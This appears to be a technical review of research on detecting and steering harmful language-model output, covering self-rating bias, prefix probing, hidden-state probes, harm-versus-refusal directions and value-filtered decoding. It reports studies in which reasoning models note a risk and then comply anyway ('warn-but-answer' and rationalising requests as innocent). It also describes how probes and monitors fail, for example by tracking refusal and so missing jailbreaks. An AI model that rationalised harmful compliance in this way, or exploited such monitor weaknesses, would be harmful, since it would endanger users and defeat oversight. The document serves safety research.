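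The bias is easy to miss in testing because it's strongest when a model rates something it has just produced. Khullar and colleagues measured how well ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's ratings of its own code scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 as a follow-up, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same code scored 0.99 even as a follow-up, so a developer who tested a model only on examples it didn't write would see no problem.

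Most of these tests concerned code and tool use, though the models were similarly lenient towards essays on ethical questions. RAIN's question presents the conversation as a text to evaluate, which is close to the safer format. The follow-up format is tempting because it lets the system reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation.

### Reading a verdict from opening phrases

RAIN pays for a question and an answer every time it wants a verdict. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, get one without having the model write anything. A safety-trained model is more likely to open with "I'm sorry, but I can't" after a harmful prompt than after a harmless one. Their system attaches several such refusals to the prompt, then several agreeable openings such as "Sure! Here's", and looks up how probable the model finds each:

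s(prompt) = average log p(refusals | prompt) − average log p(agreements | prompt)

Both averages are per token, so that length alone doesn't lower a phrase's average. If the refusals average −1.2 and the agreements −3.0, the score is 1.8. The system flags the prompt when the score passes a threshold.

The choice of phrases makes a large difference, so Yang and colleagues search for them in advance. Starting from 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, their program extends phrases one token at a time and keeps those whose probability differs most between the two groups. Some are phrases a person might have picked, such as "I strongly discourage" for Qwen2.5-72B. Others are nonsense, such as "denison", which was one of the best "agreement" phrases for Qwen3-32B. The score is therefore better understood as a statistical measure of how the model reacts to a prompt than as an opinion the model could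 state.

The check takes 3 to 15 milliseconds because the system reuses work the model already does to process the prompt. It is also accurate on most models. The table compares it with asking the same model in words whether the prompt is unsafe. The scores are F1 averages over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Asked in words | Opening phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Phi-4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
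| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.9 | 78.6 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored 85.6 on the same prompts. The method loses six or seven points on the two Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before they answer, probably because such a model opens with its reasoning and its first words are a weaker sign of whether it will refuse. With handwritten phrases, the scores for Qwen3-8B tended to be higher for harmless prompts than for harmful ones, the reverse of what they should be.

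Prefix Probing scores only the prompt, so it can stop a response before it starts but can't steer one.

### Recognising harm without avoiding it

Yang and colleagues also checked whether a model that recognises a harmful prompt goes on to answer it safely. They asked each model whether harmful prompts from a dataset OpenAI built for testing moderation were unsafe. In a separate run, the same model answered the prompts with no extra safety instructions, and an automatic evaluator scored the answers for harm. For about 5 percent of the prompts, the model correctly called the prompt unsafe in the first run but gave a harmful answer in the second.

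That figure is a share of all the harmful prompts, including those the model answered safely, so the share of harmful answers that a warning might have prevented could be much larger. The experiment also produced the verdict and the answer in separate runs, and the second run used nothing from the first.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to translate 94 hateful passages, a task that is harmless apart from the material. In one condition, the prompt told the model to do a safety check before translating. Five of the models then produced harmful translations less than 5 percent of the time. The rate for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell by 72 percentage points to 27.7 percent. Every model acted in line with its safety verdict in more than 93.5 percent of cases.

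Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful content from harmless but don't always use this ability. The result is striking for such a small change in the prompt, but every passage in the test was hateful, so a model that refused to translate anything after a safety check would have scored perfectly. The models were also old by 2026; the newest were GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.

There is causal evidence that recognising harm and producing it rely on partly separate machinery. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that harmful answers depend on. For each weight W they computed

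I(W) = W × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to a given harmful response. The product estimates how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, and a strongly negative value marks a weight that supports the response. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for harmful responses, except those that ordinary tasks also needed, for a total of five to ten weights in every million.

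The models then produced far less harmful text, even under jailbreaks. They could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was dangerous about them, though they also refused some harmless questions about money. Removing the weights behind refusal, by contrast, left the ability to write harmful text intact. These results make the 5 percent in Yang and colleagues' experiment less puzzling, because a model can be able to label a sentence harmful without that label having much influence on the next word it writes.

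*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar separation between detection and response in political censorship. All nine open models it examined detected politically sensitive questions, but some answered factually while others deflected or recited propaganda. This is only an analogy for harm, but it suggests that how a model responds to a topic it recognises depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

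### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it can state a verdict and act on it in one run, without a search. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that this reasoning affects whether a model refuses or complies. Fixing the text of the reasoning made the outcome much more predictable. In models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused.

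But a model often reaches a verdict early in its reasoning and then doesn't follow it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised and undisguised requests. In nearly 80 percent of the unsafe answers they analysed, the model had noted the risk before it complied. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7 percent. Other language models judged whether the answers were unsafe and whether the reasoning had mentioned a risk.

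More than half of these failures followed a pattern that Mao and colleagues call "warn-but-answer", where the model adds a disclaimer and then answers as if that were enough. In most of the rest, the model justified answering by interpreting the request as innocent, for example by reasoning that someone asking how to build a bomb could be a student. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of rationalisation in models after further training on harmless reasoning problems.

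The reversal can come late in the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to compute a refusal score, which measures how strongly a model's hidden states signalled refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

Judging requests may be easy for models, as these results suggest, but small reasoning models can struggle to judge answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, gave such models a written safety policy and asked whether answers to jailbreak prompts complied with it. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters did about as well as random guessing. Ordinary safety training made the models' own answers much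 safer but didn't fix their judgement, and an 8-billion-parameter version got worse at judging as its answers improved. The correct labels came from Llama Guard 3, so some of the disagreement may be due to Llama Guard's errors.

This test is more relevant to RAIN, because RAIN has the model judge the response. It suggests that the near-chance verdicts of the 7B LLaMA models weren't just a weakness of 2023 models, since small models with long chains of thought can fail in the same way.

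### Training a model to check its draft

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained models on judging alone. They collected the models' own answers, had Claude Sonnet 4 write a critique and a verdict for each, and trained the models to reproduce about 6,000 of these. The training gave the models no safe answers to imitate, but they began to answer more safely, including under kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. So learning to judge can change what a model writes without any search, although in this case the model learns Claude's standard.

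Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, train models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, in reasoning hidden from the user, then compare it with a safety policy before answering or declining. The order matters because a jailbreak disguises the request, and the harm is often much plainer in the summary than in the question. The model can also respond supportively to a user who mentions self-harm, whereas a filter could only block.

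Cao and colleagues found that instructions alone were not enough to produce this behaviour reliably, which seems to conflict with the success of Chu and colleagues' safety check. The results probably differ because the hateful passages were in plain view, while the requests in jailbreak prompts are disguised. However, training on 500 examples worked about as well as training on the full set of 80,000.

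Checking one summary once takes far less compute than RAIN's repeated searches, but it examines the answer in much less detail. A summary of the burglary answer might read "describes how Victorian burglars worked and how the police responded", which omits the sentence about the lock, so that sentence would go unchecked. Cao and colleagues also offer a faster variant that learns to skip the draft and the check for ordinary questions. The student's question looks ordinary, so this variant would probably answer it without a check.

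## How precisely do hidden states show where harm begins?

A probe can score every token of the burglary answer, including those in the sentence about the lock, which a summary would leave out. The probe's training labels largely determine how well its scores single out that sentence, but such labels rarely mark where in a response the harm is.

### From hidden states to a running score

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list for each token, h₁, h₂ and so on, and compute

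z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line turns z into p, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. To train the probe, a program runs labelled examples through the language model, which stays unchanged, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. After training, scoring a new token takes one multiplication for each number in the list, plus a sum.

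Scores for single tokens are noisy, so He and colleagues average z over the latest 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their probe at Anthropic. If one token scores 8 in a harmless passage where the others score −4, the average rises only to −3.25, which is a probability of 4 percent. When the probe is in use, they smooth the result a second time:

running score = 0.1 × latest average + 0.9 × previous running score

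Suppose a perfect probe scores each token of the burglary answer, which has seven sentences of thirty tokens each. It gives −4 to every token about history and 3 to every token of the sixth sentence, which is about the lock. The table shows the resulting curve as probabilities.

| Position in the answer | Single token | Average of 16 tokens | Smoothed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence five, last token | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
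| Sentence six, 10th token | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Sentence six, 17th token | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Sentence six, last token | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sentence seven, 7th token | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Sentence seven, 14th token | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the single-token scores mark the sentence exactly. The smoothed curve crosses the threshold at the 17th token of the lock sentence and stays above it until the 13th token of the next sentence, about the police. Smoothing would therefore make even a perfect probe place the harm about half a sentence late. This delay matters little if the system stops the response, although the student would see half of the instructions. It matters more if the system edits the text only while the score is high, because the system would leave the first half of the lock sentence unchanged and alter the first half of the harmless police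 sentence.

### One label for a whole response

Real probes are far from perfect, partly because most datasets give one label to a whole response. A developer can copy that label to every token, but in the burglary answer this would label 180 harmless tokens as harmful. In a large dataset, such wrong labels partly cancel out because harmless responses also mention gaslight and servants' doors. The probe then learns how often responses with a given opening are labeled harmful, which isn't the same as whether the opening itself is harmful.

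Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, correct the copied labels during training. ShieldHead is a small neural network that reads the hidden state from the model's last layer and gives each token a probability of being unsafe. For each class, safe and unsafe, the training program keeps a prototype, which is a running average of the hidden states that the network currently classifies with most confidence. It compares every token with both prototypes to get a score s, then moves the token's label towards it:

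new label = m × old label + (1 − m) × s

The value of m falls from 0.98 to 0.5 over the course of training. Suppose "gaslight" starts with the copied label 1, for unsafe, and its hidden state is close to the safe prototype, so that s is 0.1. When m is 0.98, an update lowers the label only to 0.98. When m is 0.5, the same update lowers it to 0.55. Early updates are kept small because the network's classifications are still too unreliable to correct the labels.

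ShieldHead is also trained on the original label, which Xuan and colleagues call sentence-level although it covers a whole prompt or response. The network predicts this label from the last token, once it has processed the full text. The total loss adds the errors on whole prompts and responses to a weighted error on tokens. The table shows how removing each part affected average F1 scores.

| Training | Prompts | Responses |
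|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Whole-text labels only | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Both kinds, token labels left uncorrected | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Token labels only | 73.7 | 77.6 |

Uncorrected token labels gave slightly worse results than no token labels, as one would expect if copying the label misleads the network. In the main comparison, ShieldHead, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged 84.3 on two sets of responses, against 84.1 for WildGuard and 81.5 for Llama Guard 3. ShieldHead adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to write a token.

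Those scores are for whole texts. To test individual tokens, two annotators labelled 30 prompts and responses, 2,694 tokens in all, and ShieldHead scored an F1 of 84.7 with 78.0 percent accuracy. But the annotators marked everything after the first unsafe token as unsafe too, so 65 percent of the tokens were labelled unsafe, and a detector that flagged every token would have scored an F1 of 78.6. ShieldHead's training data also had few cases like the student's. Only 27 of its 37,976 pairs of prompts and responses combined a safe prompt with an unsafe response.

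To avoid correcting labels token by token, He and colleagues apply the label only to the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows in an exchange. Those eight must score high in a harmful exchange, where the rest can stay low, and must score low in a harmless one. The lock sentence contains fifteen such windows, so it could supply all eight high scores without any from the history. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's production probes also emphasise the highest-scoring parts, but He and colleagues argue that this lets a few technical terms dominate the decision, even when the training data includes plenty of harmless specialist text. Requiring high scores in eight windows, and penalising uneven scores in harmless exchanges, raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1 percent false positive rate by 36 percent in relative terms.

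Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, instead assume that a response starts harmless and, if it turns harmful, stays harmful. They train their probe to score the first ten tokens as harmless, to match the response's label on the last ten, and to change its score rarely in between, preferably towards harmful. The probe also carries a memory from token to token, so that evidence can accumulate. The assumption suits a system that stops at the first alarm but, like Qwen3Guard's training labels, doesn't account for responses that become harmless again.

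A third option is to take the location from an external classifier. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) used the streaming version of Qwen3Guard to find the token where each unsafe training response turned unsafe, which it found in 88 percent of them. They labelled sampled tokens 0 before that point and 1 from there on. They then used these labels to train ToRA, a small add-on that reruns the model's upper layers with slight changes and reads the result, so it can compute features that the original hidden states may lack.

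### How close the first alarm comes

Zibakhsh and colleagues also directly measured how precisely detectors locate where harm begins, on the 813 marked responses that StreamGuard's developers had used. They compared ToRA with Qwen3Guard and SingProbe, which reads unmodified hidden states from three layers. Each detector used a threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of a set of safe responses.

| Detector | Unsafe responses caught | First alarm inside the unsafe part | Median delay |
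|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |

SingProbe's alarms were in the right place about 86 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Qwen3Guard's. The probe's main weakness was therefore missing unsafe responses altogether, and when it caught one, it was typically as quick as the external classifier. As in StreamGuard's test, though, the unsafe sentence usually comes first, so the results provide little evidence about harm that begins partway through a response.

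The test is also limited because Zibakhsh and colleagues passed existing responses through Qwen3-0.6B, one token at a time, whereas in deployment the probe has to work on text the model is generating itself. Li, Wu and colleagues had identified this limitation in earlier work on streaming probes. They noted that researchers usually probe a model's hidden states as it processes text written by people or other models.

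To test probes under more realistic conditions, Li, Wu and colleagues built StreamGuardBench, in which ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets. It contains 268,000 prompts and responses, labeled by the language model Kimi-K2. They scored each probe twice, once on its verdict at the last token and once counting an alarm at any token as a flag, as a live system would. On one dataset, ShieldHead's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.33 under the second rule, while Kelp's fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. The researchers retrained ShieldHead themselves and were promoting Kelp, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution, but some drop is likely when a probe has to be right at every token.

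They also trained probes for one model on another model's responses. For Qwen3-8B, training on responses from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training on its own, but responses from Llama-3.1-8B worked noticeably worse, especially when any single token could trigger the alarm. So the source of the text seems to matter, though less between closely related models. StreamGuardBench's text is realistic, unlike that of the 813 marked responses, but its labels cover only whole responses and don't show where the harm is. An alarm on a harmless first word therefore counts as a success if the response later turns harmful.

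### Following a response from its first token

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, track how hidden states move while a model answers a jailbreak. A jailbreak disguises the request but not the answer, so as the model complies, its hidden states should come to resemble those for openly harmful text. The method is "training-free" in the sense that no probe learns weights, but it does need labelled examples. From 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, the researchers estimate the centre and spread of two regions among the hidden states of each of eight layers. For each new token they compute

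r = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the malicious centre

The distances account for how widely each region spreads in different directions. If a token's hidden state is 9 units from the harmless centre and 4 from the malicious one, r is 9 − 4 = 5. The system averages r over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, then combines the layers and smooths the result over time to get a score. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks the model, in words, whether the text so far is safe. The system resets the score if the model answers that the text is safe, and ends the response if it answers that the text is unsafe.

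The test used twelve kinds of jailbreak on four open models. Without a defence, the average attack success rate ranged from 52 to 75 percent across the models. TrajGuard reduced it to between 2 and 10 percent. The external guards generally did worse, with averages of 7 to 9 percent for Qwen3Guard and 20 to 26 percent for Llama Guard 3, although on Mistral-7B Qwen3Guard averaged 9 percent and TrajGuard 10. The external guards screened only the prompts, so they could not catch harmful text in the models' responses.

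Much of TrajGuard's precision comes from the spoken verdict. The distance score alone flagged 18.4 percent of harmless prompts, while the full system flagged 1.0 percent. Moving towards the malicious region is evidently a reason to look closer but not a reliable sign of harm. The average alarm came between the 18th and the 86th token depending on the attack, and was latest for an attack that hides the request inside nested fiction. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these positions with the point where the text became harmful, so they show that the alarms came early but not that they came where the harm began.

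*ForeSight* reads the hidden state just after the first token and predicts whether the finished response will be harmful, before there is any harm to locate. For each layer, it uses a linear classifier to find the numbers in the hidden state that matter most and discards the rest. It then averages groups of numbers that rise and fall together, gives more weight to layers that predicted better, and passes the result to a small neural network. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a similar selection across layers for a detector that can also score a response as it streams.

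The researchers tested ForeSight on five benchmarks with two models. They had three language models label each finished response and kept only those on which all three agreed, which removes many borderline cases. F1 scores ranged from 63.7 to 79.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.0 to 83.1 for Qwen3-8B. In nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, ForeSight scored higher than every method it was compared with, including guard models that had seen the first ten tokens. The best score may rest on a single harmful response, because the published figures fit a test set of 94 responses in which ForeSight correctly flagged the only harmful one and wrongly flagged one other. When the researchers trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, average F1 for Llama-3.1-8B was between 42 and 59.

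The accuracy of a prediction this early also has a limit that better training can't raise. Because the system normally samples its tokens, the same first token can lead to a burglary answer with the lock sentence or to one without it. The hidden state after "Burglars" can at best encode the probability that such a sentence will follow, so it can't be used to predict with certainty that the sixth sentence will be the problem.

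### Harm and refusal

ForeSight's success may owe a lot to detecting refusals rather than harm. Whether a safety-trained model will refuse is often settled by its first token, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", and refusals are nearly always harmless. This signal helps predict whether a response will be harmful, but it can't locate a harmful sentence within an answer where the model has complied.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so the two can differ. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens after the instruction. At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless ones that it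 accepted. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted cluster at the end of the prompt. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

The average difference between two clusters gives a direction, which researchers can add to the hidden states to see what changes. Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers can't use refusals to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a user's request, such as how to make a cake, could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible replies. In this test, the reply that sounds like a refusal, "No", means the request is harmless. The model normally says "No". Adding the harm direction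 changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the researchers' slides put the similarity between the two directions at about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

"Refusal" may be too strong a name for the second direction. In a discussion of the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction brings out words that mean refusal, and that it is still an open question whether models also represent the decision to decline.

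Later work also separates harm from refusal, but the studies differ on which layers show the separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, and that the change that accompanies refusal is nearly unrelated to the harm direction at every layer. But *HARC* found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two are closely linked in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. The studies used different models and computed the directions differently, so a developer can't assume that a layer that separates harm from refusal in one model will do so in another.

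A probe trained to detect harm can easily end up detecting refusal instead. Safety-trained models refuse most openly harmful requests, so harm and refusal nearly coincide in ordinary training data, and a probe can reach high accuracy by tracking either one. Many probes also read the last token of the prompt, where the refusal signal dominates. A probe that tracks refusal would fail on jailbreaks that work by suppressing refusal, which are among the cases a safeguard most needs to catch. It would also not flag any part of the burglary answer, since the student's request gave the model no reason to refuse.

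Reading hidden states at the right position can help detect harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the harm clusters at the end of the instruction. On jailbreaks of Qwen2 that rely on persuasion, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. Its signal also changed little after the model was trained further to accept harmful requests. Both results concern prompts, so they don't show how well the same clusters would identify a harmful sentence in a response. The harm direction also varies more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction does, so a probe trained on weapons questions might not detect advice on burglary.

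### Whose judgement a probe expresses

Khatri and colleagues ask whether a model "already knows" when content is harmful, and their results suggest that it does. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. F1 scores were 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak score covers only the dataset's undisguised requests, not its jailbreaks. The researchers also conclude that the safety information is linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum could extract it, but they didn't test this, because their probe was a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters. The probe also gives only one score per example, so the experiment doesn't show where harm begins.

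Each of these probes was trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, so the results may not hold for other prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell harmful questions from ordinary instructions. It was 99.5 percent accurate on new examples from the same sources, but detected only 29 percent and 42 percent of the harmful prompts in two other collections. They then trained probes on several collections and replaced the harmful content in the prompts, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one collection, the Llama probe correctly classified only 21 percent of the altered prompts as harmless. That rose to 96 percent when the researchers also rephrased the prompts.

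Those probes had learned how harmful questions are phrased, and a classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on data like the training data. The hidden states may still contain a signal closer to harm itself. But the harmless examples were everyday instructions that seldom resemble harmful questions, so training did little to make the probes rely on that signal. High accuracy on one dataset isn't enough to show that a probe has found the model's own assessment of harm.

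Even a probe that generalises well applies the standard of whoever labelled its training data. If a developer labelled every mention of the police as harmful, the same training would probably produce an excellent detector of police mentions, but that wouldn't show that the model disapproved of the police. A successful probe shows that the hidden states differ between texts labelled harmful and texts labelled harmless, but not that the model treats the difference as one of harm.

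The cake experiment gives better evidence, because adding the harm direction changes the model's own answers about harm. A follow-up, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports that adding a harm direction reversed only 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. A probe whose weights lie close to such a direction plausibly reflects the model's assessment, although people still chose the examples that defined the direction. A more direct test would check whether the probe matches the external label or the model's own answer on texts where the two disagree.

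An operator may not want to use the model's own harm assessment. If the generator misclassifies the lock sentence as social history, a probe trained on the operator's labels could still flag it, provided that its hidden states differ at all from those of the surrounding sentences.

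## How can a harm score change the next token?

A probe's score affects the output only if the system acts on it. If the score rises partway through the sentence about the lock, the system can stop the response or make the model write different words. To change the words, the system needs a score for each token the model might write next and a rule for choosing a token based on those scores.

### Scoring a token by where it leads

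Suppose the sixth sentence of the burglary answer has reached "Most burglars got past the lock by", and only three tokens are likely to come next: "bribing", "forcing" and "inserting". None of them is harmful. What matters is how the response will probably turn out after each one, which is what the value function measures:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P( finished response is safe | x, y₁…yₜ )

The probability applies when the model writes the rest of the response without steering. A value of 0.8 means that about 80 of 100 such continuations would be safe. StreamGuard forecasts nearly the opposite quantity, expected harm, but averages it over continuations by several models, whereas a value function is specific to one model.

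A system could estimate V by sampling many continuations after every candidate token, but that would be far too slow for ordinary use. RAIN's search does this on a small scale, using the model's own verdicts as scores. Most steering methods instead use a predictor trained in advance. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) showed how to train a scorer of partial text as a value function, which linked this kind of steering to the reinforcement learning that developers use to align models.

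The predictor in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* is a small neural network that reads the generator's hidden states. The researchers sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, had a language model label each finished response, and copied that label to every token in the response. Copied labels make it harder for a probe to locate harm within a response, but they suit a value function, which only has to predict the finished response's label.

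### Reweighting tokens or forbidding them

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to token y, and q(y) the probability after steering. One approach is to favour tokens with high values while staying close to the model's normal behaviour. The system chooses q to maximise

Σ q(y)V(y) − (1/λ) Σ q(y) log( q(y) / π(y) )

The first sum is the average value after the next token. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from π and is zero only when they are identical. A larger λ makes that distance cheaper, so the steering gets stronger. At the best q, shifting a little probability from one token to another can't improve the total, so V(y) − (1/λ) log( q(y)/π(y) ) must be the same for every token. Rearranging gives

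q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( λV(y) )

where ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

Value-filtered decoding instead forbids every token whose value is below a threshold c, and otherwise stays as close to π as it can:

q(y) = π(y) / Z if V(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. These tokens keep their original proportions, because any other split would increase the KL divergence. The table applies both rules to the three tokens, using made-up values.

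| Next token | Value | Unsteered | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Filter, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bribing" | 0.98 | 30% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 37.5% |
| "forcing" | 0.80 | 50% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 21.6% | 62.5% |
| "inserting" | 0.10 | 20% | 17.7% | 5.0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Average value | | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With λ at 0.2, steering has almost no effect. Values lie between 0 and 1, so steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. With λ at 10, the probability of "inserting" falls almost to zero, but "bribing" also becomes more likely than "forcing", even though both usually lead to safe text. The filter removes "inserting" and leaves the other two in their original ratio of 3 to 5. Of the options in the table, the filter interferes least with the choice between acceptable words, but it isn't the safest.

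Reweighting depends only on the differences between values. If all three values were 0.1 lower, the reweighted probabilities would be the same. The filter compares each value with a fixed threshold, so it does nothing when every candidate is above it. Reweighting still makes at least small changes in that case, because the candidates' values are never quite equal. In the experiments in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, the filter left many responses unchanged, while the other steering methods altered every one.

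An older rule simply adds the score. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely tokens and compute

score(y) = LM(y) + w · r(y)

Here LM(y) is the model's own output for the token, r(y) is a reward for the text including that token, and w sets the strength of the reward. The simplest version picks the token with the highest score. If LM(y) is a probability and the values above are the rewards, "forcing" has the highest score until w reaches about 1.1, and then "bribing" does. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which used ARGS as a baseline, adds the reward to the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Sampling from those sums at the standard temperature is the same as exponential reweighting among the k tokens, with w in place of λ.

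The reward in ARGS comes from a separate model trained to predict which of two complete responses people prefer. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, steering LLaMA-7B this way raised the average reward by 19.6 percent compared with always choosing the most likely token. The same reward model steered and scored the text, but GPT-4 also rated the steered answers as equal or better in 64 percent of comparisons. The average reward rose with the weight w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over coherent text. The reward model's limits may also contribute, since it has to judge fragments after training on whole responses, and even with whole responses it picked the preferred one only 75 percent of the time. The method also takes a fairly large amount of computation, since at the usual setting it needs ten reward scores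 for every token.

### What the filter guarantees

If the value function is exact, filtering can't lower the chance of a safe response. The value before a token is the average of the values after each possible token, weighted by their probabilities. For the three tokens this is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.71. Dropping the lowest values from an average can't reduce it, so at the last token of a response the filtered choice is at least as safe as the normal one. At the token before that, V is calculated for a model that finishes without the filter, but the model actually finishes with it, which is at least as safe. The same reasoning applies to each earlier token, back to the first. The proof requires at least one permitted token at every step.

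The filter also has a limit on how often it can disturb responses that would have been safe without it. This happens when the value of such a response dips below c somewhere along the way. If p is a prompt's chance of getting a safe response, then

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

with the average taken over the prompts behind the safe responses. A simple count shows why. Take 1,000 responses to prompts with p = 0.9, so that 900 are safe and 100 are not, and set c to 0.2. Consider each response whose value dips below 0.2, at the moment it first does so. By the definition of value, fewer than a fifth of these responses will end up safe, so there is less than one safe response for every four unsafe ones. Only 100 unsafe responses exist, so the filter disturbs at most 25 of the 900 safe ones, or 2.8 percent.

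The paper's own proof follows the odds of harm, relative to where they started:

S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

Among responses that end up safe, S starts at 1 and behaves like a player's money in a fair game, where its expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a player who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times the starting stake. When p is 0.9, a value of 0.2 corresponds to S = 4 × 9 = 36, so a safe response has at most a 1 in 36 chance of ever reaching that value, which is again 2.8 percent.

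The limit is much weaker for risky prompts. With the same threshold, it is 25 percent when p is 0.5 and 100 percent, which is no limit, when p is 0.2. The safety guarantee is also modest, since it only keeps the chance of a safe ending from falling below c, which is 20 percent here. The filter also can't undo harm in text already generated. Once the instructions for the lock are complete, the finished response will count as unsafe whatever follows, so every candidate has a value near zero and the filter permits none.

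### When the value is only an estimate

The count above assumed that fewer than a fifth of the responses scoring below 0.2 were safe. If a trained predictor makes errors such as giving 0.1 to a harmless sentence about crowbars whose true value is 0.95, most of the responses it disturbs could be safe. In the experiments, the predictor separated safe responses from unsafe ones well, but its estimates differed from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. One likely reason is that training gave extra weight to unsafe responses because they were rare, which helps detection but tends to make safe text look riskier than it is.

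Calibration restores the limit on disturbances but does not make the predictor more accurate. The researchers take safe responses held out of training, record the lowest estimated value each one reaches, and use those minimums to set the threshold c. With 999 such responses and a target of 5 percent, they choose the highest threshold that no more than 49 of the responses dip below. A new safe response from the same kind of traffic then has at most a 5 percent chance of being disturbed, however poor the estimates are. A poor predictor misses more harm, however, because its scores for safe text dip lower and force a lower threshold.

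The 5 percent target is an average over all safe responses. If few calibration responses mention locks, steering could disturb answers about Victorian burglary far more than 5 percent of the time without breaking the guarantee.

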